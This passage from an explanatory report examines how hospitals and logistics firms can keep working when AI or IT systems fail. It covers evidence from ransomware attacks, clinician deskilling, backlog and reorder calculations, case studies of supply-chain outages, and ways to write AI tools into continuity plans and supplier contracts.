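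The attacks also disabled different systems at different hospitals, including records, imaging and drug pumps, and the Medicare data can't separate the effects of losing each one. Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, the largest drop for any type of outpatient service. That suggests imaging was badly affected, but it doesn't show that missing scans caused the deaths.

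Other studies of ransomware are harder to interpret. The cyberattack review cites research on hospitals near one that had been attacked, where the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. That could mean one survivor among 22 patients, so a few cases either way would change the rate substantially. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths among inpatients at neighbouring hospitals.

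*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 had a mortality index about seven points higher that year. The attack disrupted hospitals for days, so it is unlikely to have raised the index for the whole year by that much. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems.

It can be just as hard to tell whether an outage harmed an individual patient. In 2019 an Alabama hospital lost the use of its computers for eight days. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over a baby born there with severe brain damage, who died nine months later. The suit alleged that staff could not see the fetal heart readings that would have led to an emergency caesarean.

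None of these figures can be used to predict deaths from an AI outage, because ransomware often cuts off records, scans and telephones together, while a hospital that loses only its sepsis alert keeps all of them. The studies do give hospitals a reason to plan for patients already on the wards, since ambulances can go to another hospital but a patient on a ventilator is hard to move. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients.

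### Do clinicians lose the skill?

A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the task without help. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether they can. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

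The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with ones from before the AI arrived. Doctors had found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies (226 of 795), but did so in only 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one more patient in 17 than before.

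But the study was observational, so the patients and working conditions may not have been alike. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits. Another expert, Allan Tucker, pointed to major changes in the endoscopy department during the study.

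The results with AI add to the doubts, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%, according to Sánchez. If the tool helped in Poland too, something other than lost skill was probably lowering detection in both groups. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests instead that using AI may already have affected doctors in the unaided groups of those trials, which would have made the tools look better than they were.

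Mori also worked on a separate Norwegian trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and ended before the Polish results came out. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how many of the colonoscopies found a growth of at least 5 mm.

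| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that result reassuring.

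Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up a tool permanently, but less so for one facing an outage, because its doctors would have been using the AI until it failed. The Polish study is closer to that situation, even though its evidence is weaker.

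Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI, but none of these studies tested how much is enough. Doctors who read scans could record their own reading before seeing the AI's result, which guards against automation bias and would also keep the skill in use. This is harder for colonoscopy, because an endoscopist can't easily repeat the whole examination. A unit could give experienced doctors one session without AI every fortnight, since the Norwegian study found that AI made no significant difference to their results. Less experienced doctors, whose patients did benefit from AI, could practise on recorded videos instead. Nurses and doctors can take a few minutes to score a patient or calculate a dose on paper, then compare their answer with the computer's.

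A hospital should also check its doctors' results without AI, but one doctor's figures vary too much to reveal a modest decline. A doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients could, by chance, find them in anywhere from about 20% to 37% of 100 colonoscopies. To reliably detect a fall as large as the Polish one, a unit would need roughly 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after, so it has to combine the results of several doctors.

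### Clearing the backlog

Work that staff can't finish during an outage is still there when the AI comes back. Two sums give the size of the problem:

Backlog = (arrivals per hour − capacity without AI) × hours of outage

Time to clear = backlog ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals per hour)

Suppose 60 scans an hour arrive at a large radiology service, and its staff can read 40 an hour without AI. After a five-hour outage, 100 scans are unread. With the AI back, staff can read 70 an hour, but 60 new scans still arrive each hour. The backlog shrinks by ten scans an hour and takes ten hours to clear, twice as long as the outage.

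Five hours is a realistic length for an outage. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* (Nguyen, Fe and colleagues, 2021) cites a busy emergency department whose record system went down 12 times between May 2016 and December 2017, for a total of 58 hours, an average of about five hours per outage.

If staff read the scans in order of arrival, the average wait over the 15 hours is 50 minutes. The longest wait is an hour and 40 minutes, for a scan that arrives three hours and 20 minutes into the outage. Two-thirds of the waiting happens after the AI is back. Managers who send the extra staff home as soon as the system is restored do so when the queue is longest.

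| Change | Unread when the AI returns | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 hours |
| Extra staff read 10 more an hour during the outage | 50 | 5 hours |
| Extra staff read 10 more an hour after it | 100 | 5 hours |
| One of four radiologists sorts scans instead of reading them | 150 | 15 hours |
| Restored capacity is only 65 an hour | 100 | 20 hours |

The fourth row shows how manual triage reduces reading capacity. At one minute per scan, sorting 60 new scans an hour takes up all of one radiologist's time. The other three can read only 30 an hour between them, which increases the backlog by half. Manual triage may still be worthwhile because urgent patients no longer wait in the general queue. If referring doctors mark urgent requests reliably, the radiologist can sort only the doubtful ones and spend the rest of the time reading.

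Postponing routine scans delays the work without reducing it. If the service puts off 15 routine scans an hour, only 25 other scans are unread when the outage ends, and staff can clear those in two and a half hours. The 75 postponed scans need another seven and a half hours of spare capacity, so the total is still ten hours, as before. But the service can choose patients who can safely wait and spread their scans over the following week.

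The more work an AI tool saves, the larger the backlog when it fails. In a Swedish trial of breast screening cited by Sánchez, AI cut the reading workload by 44%. If a service with the same saving reduced its staff until they could only just keep up with 60 scans an hour using AI, they could read only about 34 an hour without it. A five-hour outage would leave about 130 scans unread, and the staff would have no spare capacity to clear them until the service brought in extra staff or fewer scans arrived. Breast screening can usually wait a few days, but a service that reads emergency scans should find out how many its staff can read without AI before it cuts any posts.

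## Running logistics without automated planning

A logistics company that loses its planning software may still have full shelves, fuelled trucks and a whole shift of workers, but no quick way to decide what goes where. Most goods can wait longer than a hospital patient can, but the number of decisions makes manual planning difficult. A large warehouse requires thousands of decisions an hour, and people can make only a fraction of them by hand.

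### What replaces each AI function

Much of the AI in logistics is used to plan ahead. *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026) describes how the retailer decides where to reroute or position stock before severe weather arrives. Other tools run the warehouse from minute to minute, and both kinds have simpler substitutes.

| Function | What the AI does | Manual fallback | Main weakness |
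|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Predicts how much of each product customers will need | The last good plan, then the same week last year | Misses storms, promotions and outbreaks |
| Reordering | Decides when to buy and how much | Fixed reorder points | Needs more stock and an accurate count |
| Warehouse robots | Choose storage places and fetch goods | Printed pick lists and people with trolleys | Slow, and lists soon go out of date |
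| Order handling | Reads orders and shares out scarce stock | Telephone orders on a standard form | Few orders an hour, and copying errors |
| Routing and dispatch | Plans each vehicle's stops | Last week's routes, or fixed rounds | Fewer deliveries per van |
| Staff rosters | Match shifts to the expected work | Repeat the last rota | Ignores sickness and changes in volume |

The last good plan is usually the best place to start. If the company saves a two-week forecast every night outside the planning system, buyers can work from it for several days before they need a cruder method. They should abandon it sooner after an event the forecast could not have included, such as a flood or a competitor's closure.

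### Why manual work falls short at scale

In a hypothetical warehouse, robots bring shelves to 20 workers, who each pick 150 items an hour. In an eight-hour shift they pick 24,000 items. Someone walking the aisles with a printed list might pick 50 an hour, so the same 20 people would pick 8,000, and the warehouse would need 60 people to match the original output.

Extra staff may not be able to run an automated warehouse by hand. In some warehouses, robots lift bins out of a dense grid with no aisles, so people can't reach the goods. In others, the software puts each delivery wherever there is space, so insulin needles might be in three different places that only the database shows. The labels may also be codes that only a scanner can read. A company that wants a manual fallback for such a building has to arrange it in advance, for example by keeping essential products in an ordinary aisle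 with labels people can read.

Printed stock lists go out of date quickly. If a warehouse has 60 cases of a product and ships 12 an hour, a list printed five hours ago still shows 60 cases when the shelf is empty. Staff can keep a paper tally at each shelf, but someone has to enter every movement before the planning system restarts, or it will plan from the old figures. Picking 8,000 items a day by hand for three days produces 24,000 entries. At 30 seconds each, typing them in would take 200 hours, and recounting the shelves may be quicker.

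Stock records may be wrong even before a system fails. Shop workers surveyed for Scandit's *AI Plans Outrun Store Realities* (2026) reported that the records matched the shelves less than half the time. Scandit sells scanning software and has an interest in that result, but a manager could test it locally by counting 50 products and comparing the counts with the records.

### Reordering without a forecast

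A fixed reorder point is the stock level at which a buyer places the next order:

Reorder point = average daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock

Suppose a medical wholesaler ships an average of 200 boxes of surgical gloves a day and a new delivery takes four days. It will ship about 800 boxes while it waits. The safety stock covers busier days and late deliveries.

To set the safety stock, the wholesaler needs to know how much daily use varies. If the standard deviation, a measure of the usual distance from the average, is 50 boxes a day, then over four days it is 50 × √4, or 100 boxes. Multiplying by 1.65 gives 165 boxes, enough to last until the delivery arrives about 95% of the time. That assumes that one day's use doesn't affect the next and that deliveries are always on time. If the delivery time also has a standard deviation of one day, the calculation becomes:

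1.65 × √(100² + 200²) ≈ 370 boxes

The reorder point is therefore 800 + 370 = 1,170 boxes. Unreliable deliveries account for more than half of the safety stock, so the wholesaler could store about 200 fewer boxes with a supplier that always delivered on the fourth day.

| What happens after the order | Boxes left when the delivery arrives |
|---|---|
| Normal use, delivery on time | 370 |
| Normal use, delivery a day late | 170 |
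| Use rises by half, delivery on time | None; 30 short |
| Use rises by half, delivery a day late | None; 330 short |

The last two rows show what the company loses without a forecast. A good model might have predicted the rise from a flu outbreak and ordered early, but the fixed point stays at 1,170 until somebody changes it. Planners should recalculate the points before each season and print them.

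Buyers also have to count what is already on its way. If the normal order is 1,400 boxes, a week's supply, and the stock is below the reorder point of 1,170 on four mornings in a row, a buyer who looks only at the shelf could order each time, for a total of 5,600 boxes, or four weeks' supply. A paper list of open orders prevents this.

Switching to fixed reorder points can cause a surge of work. Suppose the AI reordered gloves when stock fell to 960 boxes, because its forecasts were accurate enough to need less safety stock. On the first morning without it, every product whose stock is between the old and new reorder points needs an order at once. For 7,000 similar products, each normally reordered once a week, that means about 2,000 orders that day instead of 1,000. At two minutes an order, the buyers face 67 hours of work. They should start with the products that would do the most harm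 if they ran out and that have the fewest days of stock left.

A simpler version needs no stock record. Staff keep the reorder quantity in a second bin, and when the first bin is empty they open the second and place an order. This works even when every computer is down, but it suits a hospital storeroom better than a warehouse with thousands of products.

When automated forecasting resumes, planners should mark the days of the outage so that the model doesn't treat empty shelves as a lack of demand. If a product normally sells 100 a day but sold nothing for five days because it was out of stock, its average over four weeks falls to 82. Orders based on that average would be 18% too small, and the product could soon run out again.

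### Four attacks on shared suppliers

The best-documented disruptions began with cyberattacks rather than AI faults, but they still show how long staff can work manually without a planning or processing system, and how much of the normal volume they can handle.

| Attack | What stopped | AI involved? | Fallback | How long | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis, June 2024 | Blood testing in south-east London | None reported | Other laboratories | About three months | More than £32 million |
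| Blue Yonder, November 2024 | Staff scheduling and fresh-food warehouse systems | It sells AI planning tools; no AI fault reported | Pen and paper; a backup system at Morrisons | Days or longer, depending on the customer | Not known |
| UNFI, June 2025 | Ordering, picking and shipping of groceries | None reported | Pen and paper; best-selling products first | About three weeks | $350–400 million in lost sales |
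| Collins Aerospace, September 2025 | Airport check-in, boarding and baggage systems | None reported | Manual check-in | Ten days before Brussels began replacing the system | Not known |

The ransomware attack on **Blue Yonder** comes closest to an AI case. More than 3,000 companies use its supply chain software, which applies AI to model demand and adjust stock, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. The attack disrupted the systems Blue Yonder hosts for customers on 21 November 2024, but the reported damage was mostly to more ordinary functions, such as staff scheduling. Fortune (2024) reported that Starbucks lost the use of its scheduling system and returned to recording shifts and hours on paper. ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* reports that about 11,000 stores were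 affected. If the paper records took each store an extra half-hour a day, they added about 5,500 hours of work daily across the company.

The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost its warehouse systems for fresh food in a ransomware attack on its supplier Blue Yonder. *BIC, Starbucks, Morrisons continue recovery after Blue Yonder ransomware attack*, published by The Record, reported that several customers, including Starbucks and Morrisons, were still recovering days later. Morrisons said its backup was "working well", according to SupplyChain360. But GBHackers, citing the trade magazine The Grocer, reported that product availability in Morrisons' wholesale and convenience outlets fell to as little as 60% of normal. Both could be true, because a backup can run without faults and still handle too little, and the two reports may describe different days. A continuity plan should therefore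 state the share of normal volume the backup has to carry.

UNFI, a wholesaler that supplies about 30,000 American grocery stores, had a much wider failure. It noticed intruders on 5 June 2025 and shut down its whole network the next evening, according to Carrier Management (2025). One forklift driver described being sent home that Friday. Managers couldn't phone other workers to tell them not to come in, because the contact details or the phones depended on the same systems. Some drivers came back on Sunday and prepared shipments with pen and paper. A group of co-operative grocers asked UNFI to send only top-selling products, and told its members that this was the only way to get deliveries moving.

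Limiting the range to best-sellers makes manual picking much easier, because staff need to find a few hundred products instead of many thousands. It works poorly for medicines, though, because it would leave out a rarely used antidote. Some pharmacies that depended on UNFI could not fill prescriptions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network’s vulnerability* (2025). A distributor that handles both food and medicine needs a separate short list of products that patients can't go without.

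By 13 June most UNFI distribution centres were shipping again, still with manual workarounds, and on 26 June the company announced that it had restored its core systems (UNFI, 2025). Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales* reports that the main ordering platform was back within ten days. UNFI's annual revenue is about $31 billion, or $85 million a day, so it lost the equivalent of four to five days' sales in a disruption of about three weeks. The loss was smaller than three weeks' sales partly because of the manual work and partly because some systems came back early.

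The manual work was expensive. The attack cost UNFI $65–75 million before tax, including $20 million for extra labour, spoiled goods and inefficiency, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that the company expected its insurance to be adequate. A smaller distributor should check whether its policy covers overtime and spoilage as well as computer repairs.

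Collins Aerospace runs MUSE, software that many airlines share for check-in, boarding and baggage. Ransomware disabled it on Friday 19 September 2025, and airports had to process passengers by hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025). Brussels cancelled half of its flights that Sunday, DW reported. Airport Technology reported an early count of 217 cancelled flights across the three worst-affected airports, and said that the smaller German airport of Münster Osnabrück quickly became self-sufficient.

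Brussels Airport kept cancelling about 10% of its flights until 29 September, when it began to install a replacement system, according to the encyclopedia article *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*. Collins also supplied the replacement. By then, manual check-in had handled most of the traffic for over a week. It worked far better than manual entry of flight plans had in 2023, when air traffic staff could enter less than a tenth of the normal number. Airlines could check people in at desks that already existed, and many passengers presumably had boarding passes on their phones.

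### Blood tests after the Synnovis attack

Synnovis analyses blood samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Ransomware disabled its computers on 3 June 2024. According to NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack*, the attack affected organisations including two large hospital groups (Guy's and St Thomas', and King's College Hospital) and the family doctors in six boroughs.

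As a fallback, the hospitals sent samples to other laboratories. In its *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*, NHS England thanked those laboratories for three months of help and acknowledged that some patients were still waiting for blood tests. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, and Manx Radio reported 1,100 delayed cancer treatments and more than 1,000 postponed operations. Synnovis put its own costs at over £32 million, according to Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack*.

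The attack also reduced blood stocks. Laboratories normally match a donor's blood to the patient's before a transfusion. Hospitals that could not do this quickly enough used type O, which is safe for most people, and so used it faster than usual. A week after the attack, NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies English hospitals, appealed for type O donors. In July it issued an amber alert, a formal warning of low stocks, and gave the attack as one of the causes. A forecast based on normal use would have missed this rise in demand, because the hospitals' fallback caused it. Planners should therefore ask what each fallback will use more of, such as type O blood, paper forms or couriers.

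One patient died unexpectedly at King's College Hospital during the disruption. The hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls it the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death. The finding comes from a review of one patient's care, so it is firmer evidence of cause than the American mortality statistics, but it does not show how many other patients were harmed.

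### AI failures in 2026

Starbucks's inventory app is a clear recent example of an AI system failing in a supply chain. The company introduced the app in September 2025 to count milk, syrups and other supplies in its cafés, and withdrew it about nine months later. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites reports that the app often miscounted or mislabelled products and missed bottles on the shelf. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, said it "got less accurate over time". That is one employee's impression, but Starbucks went back to a single way of counting.

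The failure was silent because the app kept producing counts. Addison said that wrong counts led to wrong deliveries. If a café has four cartons of oat milk but the app counts ten, and the reorder point is eight, nobody sends more. A fixed reorder point would not have helped, because it depends on the same count. The fallback had to be a person looking at the shelf. Reuters had reported the miscounts in February, about three months before the withdrawal. A weekly hand count of 20 products in a sample of cafés might have exposed the problem sooner.

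An AI dispatch system can also cause trouble by changing how people behave. Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs more than 110 Pizza Hut restaurants, is suing the chain for $100 million over Dragontail, an AI system that times kitchen orders and plans deliveries. Rogelberg (2026), in *Pizza Hut franchisee claims $100 million losses from ‘cascading operational breakdowns’*, reports Chaac's allegation that the system let DoorDash drivers see when orders would be ready, so they waited to collect several at once while the pizzas went cold. Before Dragontail, managers typed each order into a tablet and could turn away drivers with low ratings, and Chaac says that more than 90% of its orders arrived within 30 minutes.

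No court has tested these claims yet, and Pizza Hut's new contract with DoorDash may have mattered as much as the AI. If Chaac is right, a monitor that checked only Dragontail's own outputs could have missed the problem, because each planned route might have looked sensible, but delivery times would have revealed it. A company that takes a dispatch system from a franchisor or large customer should ask in advance for the right to go back to the manual method.

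The largest AI-related stoppage of 2026 was in Wuhan, China. On 31 March, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road and couldn't move. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm and went to the cars with transport officials and company staff (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media said that some stayed inside for nearly two hours (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police reported no injuries. Videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

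AI drives these cars, but it may not have caused the failure. Police blamed a "system failure", and by late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. It could have been the driving software, a central server or the mobile connection. In the San Francisco stoppage, nearly all the Waymo cars eventually drove on by themselves. In Wuhan, people had to go to the cars, which takes far longer than answering a request remotely. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they will take three hours and 20 minutes to clear 100. Stopping in the lane is also a poor safe state on a fast road, and it would be safer for a car that can still steer to pull over first.

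The taxis were out of service for much longer than the fault lasted. The authorities suspended Baidu's Wuhan service during their investigation and stopped issuing new permits across the country, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Permits resumed only after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that residents began to see the cars again in early July, some with safety drivers. A hospital that moves blood samples in driverless vans could face a similar order after an accident in another city. It would need couriers for about three months, so a list of phone numbers for one evening's breakdown would not be enough.

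## Writing AI into continuity and disaster recovery plans

If only a few experienced people remember a fallback, it is lost when they go off shift. The continuity plan therefore has to record the fallback, who starts it, how long staff can keep it going and what has to happen before the AI returns. Most organisations can use their existing plans for this instead of writing a separate one for AI. In its June 2026 guide to AI governance, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends adding each AI system to the existing continuity and recovery plans, with its own recovery time objective (RTO) and recovery point objective (RPO).

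### Fitting AI into ISO 22301 and NIST SP 800-34

ISO 22301 is the international standard for managing business continuity. The current version is the 2019 edition with a 2024 amendment. ISO is preparing a third edition, and comments on the draft closed on 10 May 2026, according to *ISO/CD 22301*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The requirements are generic, so an AI tool goes through the same steps as a boiler or a payroll system. *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), from the certification company ISOQAR, lists these steps as impact analysis and risk assessment, strategies, plans, exercises and evaluation.

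The standard's "minimum business continuity objective", the lowest level of service an organisation will accept during a disruption, is especially useful for AI. For a scan-triage tool, the objective might be that a doctor looks at every head scan within 30 minutes, with or without AI. If the plan sets no minimum, a fallback can start on time and still have far too little capacity, as the manual entry of flight plans did in 2023.

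The Art of Service's *ISO 22301:2019 8.4.4*, a compliance company's paraphrase of the clause on continuity plans, lists what each plan must contain: its purpose and scope, the team's duties, actions to take, triggers, dependencies, resources, reporting and how the response ends. Staff must also be able to access the plan when and where they need it.

The American counterpart is NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-34, 2010). NIST uses "disaster recovery plan" more narrowly than many organisations do, to mean a plan for disruptions that require moving systems to another site. A separate "information system contingency plan" covers the recovery of a single system wherever it is. Under these definitions, an AI tool that produces wrong scores in an undamaged building would not trigger the disaster recovery plan. An organisation that follows NIST should put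 the fallback in its business continuity plan and the technical repair in the tool's contingency plan.

NIST divides a contingency plan into three phases. In activation and notification, staff assess the problem and call the people they need. In recovery, they get the system working or use a temporary substitute. In reconstitution, they test the system, return to normal and close the plan.

NIST suggests basing the decision to activate the plan on the damage, the importance of the system and whether the outage is likely to last longer than the recovery time objective (RTO). These criteria could easily miss a silent failure, which causes no visible damage or outage. The plan's entry for an AI tool therefore needs a second trigger based on the tool's outputs.

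NIST also advises giving only one person, with a named successor, the authority to activate a plan. A hospital can follow this advice and still let any charge nurse pause a tool. The nurse stops the outputs on one ward, and the duty manager decides whether to activate the plan and call in extra staff.

### A filled-in plan entry

This entry is for the sepsis alert at the hypothetical hospital in the earlier examples. It covers four wards with 120 patients.

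| Item | Entry | NIST phase |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Sepsis consultant (clinical) and clinical systems manager (technical), each with a named deputy | All |
| Authority | Any charge nurse can pause the alert on one ward; the duty manager activates the plan, or the senior site nurse if the manager is unavailable | Activation |
| Trigger if unavailable | No score for the invented test patient for 15 minutes | Activation |
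| Trigger if wrong | The test patient's score is wrong, or the hourly number of alerts is outside its limits | Activation |
| Safe state | All scores disappear and screens show "Sepsis alert off" | Activation |
| Messages | Duty manager phones the four charge nurses, then the supplier's emergency line | Activation |
| Fallback | Observations every four hours for every patient, scored on a printed sheet | Recovery |
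| Minimum service | A doctor sees any patient with a high score within 30 minutes | Recovery |
| Staffing | 20 extra nursing hours a day, from one extra nurse on each eight-hour shift | Recovery |
| If it continues | Agency nurses after 24 hours; fewer planned admissions after 72 hours | Recovery |
| RTO | 3 hours if unavailable; 1 hour 30 minutes if wrong | Recovery |
| RPO | One hour of scores; no approved change to the settings | Recovery |
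| Return criteria | Scores match on 200 stored cases, and the sepsis consultant signs the log | Reconstitution |
| Last test | 14 October 2026, night shift; fallback running 25 minutes after the call; one ward had run out of score sheets | – |

The safe state has no obvious place in either framework, because both deal mainly with interruptions. It belongs in the entry because a failed tool may still show scores. The date of the last test lets a manager quickly judge how much to trust the rest of the entry.

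The staffing row is the easiest to get wrong. It relies on the earlier estimate of five extra nursing hours a day for a 30-patient ward. The Council's June guide recommends having enough staff, equipment and documentation to run the fallback for as long as the RTO. That may be too short, because the RTO is a target and the repair could take days. The guide also recommends estimating the effect of losing each AI system for an hour, a day, three days and a week, so the entry includes later steps.

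Phone calls come first in this plan because, as NIST warns, nobody can be sure that a colleague has read an email. NIST also recommends training recovery staff to do their jobs without the plan, in case they can't open it for the first few hours. Contact lists need checking more often than the rest of the plan because the people they name, such as consultants, may have left.

### What to back up besides data

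To restore its AI tool, a hospital needs the exact version of the model and everything that shapes how the model behaves, as well as its patient records.

| Item | What it includes | If the supplier hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version and the file of values it learned in training | Customer can record the version but usually can't copy the file |
| Prompts | Standing instructions and templates for a language model | Customer can copy its own, but usually not the supplier's |
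| Settings and thresholds | Alert cut-offs, muting periods, wards covered | Customer can usually export them or write them down |
| Connections | Data fields, unit conversions, login keys | Customer can keep its own side |
| Reference documents | Guidelines and drug lists that the AI looks up | Customer can copy those it provided |
| Local test set | Past cases, the right answers and the approved version's outputs | Customer can keep all of it |
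| Logs | Inputs, outputs and times | Depends on the contract |

The alert threshold can matter as much as the model. Suppose a hospital sets its sepsis alert to go off at a score of 0.6 instead of the supplier's default of 0.5. Each day 20 patients score 0.6 or more, and another 25 score between 0.5 and 0.6. If engineers restore the right model with the default threshold, alerts rise from 20 a day to 45, and the nurses may reasonably conclude that the model is broken.

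The Council recommends treating prompts like other settings, with controlled changes, numbered versions and the ability to restore an earlier version. It also wants hospitals to govern the documents an AI looks up as strictly as the model itself. It makes sense to save the model, prompts, other settings and documents together whenever the hospital approves a change. Otherwise, engineers might combine a model from June with a prompt from March, a pairing nobody has tested.

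The local test set is the most useful thing a customer can keep. The hypothetical hospital stores the records of 200 past patients, 40 of whom had sepsis. The approved model found 34 of the 40 and raised false alarms for 16 of the other 160. An ordinary predictive model should give the same scores for the same inputs, so even one changed score after a repair is a reason to investigate. Engineers should send the cases through the live data connection, because testing the model alone would miss a unit conversion error. A language model may word the same note differently each time, so reviewers need to compare facts such as the drug and dose.

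If the supplier hosts the model, the customer usually can't back up the model, the supplier's prompts or the computers they run on. The customer can record the version number, but the number is useless once the supplier has deleted that version. An AI bill of materials has the same limit, because it lists the components but doesn't include copies of them.

One way round this is for the hospital to keep its own copy of a model that anyone can download. The Council warns that such models typically come without a warranty or support, and that users have to do all the securing and validating themselves. The hospital would also need sufficiently powerful computers and staff who know how to run the model. That may be realistic for a large hospital group, but a small rural hospital will probably depend on its contract.

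### Contract terms for notice, updates and withdrawal

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's April guide includes sample contract wording that leaves many figures open to negotiation. Suppliers would have to report critical incidents within 2 hours, but the sample doesn't specify whether that time starts when the fault occurs or when the supplier discovers it, which could be weeks later for a silent failure.

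Another sample clause gives the supplier 48 hours to report a loss of accuracy beyond an agreed amount. A sepsis model that has started to miss patients could fall under either clause, so the contract should state that the shorter deadline applies. The Council's June guide allows up to 72 hours to report a compromised model where a law or contract requires notice. At the hypothetical hospital, where wrong sepsis scores delay treatment for three patients a day, nine patients would have their treatment delayed in that time.

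For planned updates, the Council's sample wording requires release notes at least 30 days ahead and a trial in the customer's test environment. The customer can delay or reject an update that fails its checks, and the supplier must support a rollback if an update makes the system unstable or less accurate. But a supplier that hosts one model for hundreds of customers may run only one version of it, and a hospital that refuses an update can't keep using the old version if it no longer exists. The rollback clause also has no deadline. A buyer should ask how long the supplier keeps each old version and how many hours it needs to restore one.

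The April guide recommends that suppliers give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before withdrawing a product. However, its sample termination clause includes an option for either side to leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A supplier could use that option to leave at least nine months sooner than the withdrawal notice would allow. The hospital should either remove the supplier's option or make it subject to the longer notice period.

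Even a well-drafted notice period depends on companies that haven't signed the contract. A start-up that builds its note-taker on another company's language model can't promise 18 months' notice unless the model company has promised it at least as much.

### What 99.9% uptime permits

The sample contract guarantees that the system will be available 99.9% of the time, measured monthly. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the permitted downtime is:

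0.1% × 43,200 ≈ 43 minutes

The supplier can use all 43 minutes in one outage, on the busiest morning of the month. Scheduled maintenance doesn't count towards the limit, so six hours of planned work on a Saturday night would be on top of the 43 minutes. Because the allowance resets each month, an outage that began 40 minutes before midnight on the last day of the month could last 80 minutes without breaching the contract.

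Most hosted AI tools need several services to work at once. The hypothetical note-taker needs the start-up's own software, the language model and a cloud region. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are working for:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7% of the time

That allows about 130 minutes of downtime a month, three times what the hospital might expect from reading any one contract. If the start-up promises 99.9% uptime for the whole service, it is promising more than its suppliers' contracts together guarantee.

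Service credits give the supplier a reason to avoid outages, but they are too small to fund a fallback. The sample contract gives the customer a negotiable credit of 5% for every 0.1 percentage points that availability falls below the target. The Accurx Scribe outage in April 2026 lasted about an hour and a half. If that was the only downtime in the month, availability was about 99.8%, and a customer on these terms would have received a 5% credit. A four-hour outage of the sepsis alert, the longest the hypothetical hospital can tolerate, would lower availability to 99.4% and earn a credit of about 20%. On a monthly fee of $10,000, that is $2,000, which might pay for a few shifts of agency nursing.

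Uptime also measures only whether the tool responds. A sepsis alert could give wrong scores all month and still have 100% uptime. The sample contract has a separate accuracy guarantee, but leaves the parties to fill in the percentage and how to measure it. The hospital's own test set would be a good basis for measuring it.

### Losing the model provider

A hospital can lose access to an AI model because the provider fails, withdraws the model or must stop under a government order. These cases differ mainly in how much warning the hospital gets and how long the loss lasts.

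The DAX Copilot failure of February 2026 delayed new notes for less than a day, but a bankrupt provider might never restore service, as Macrae's interviewees feared.

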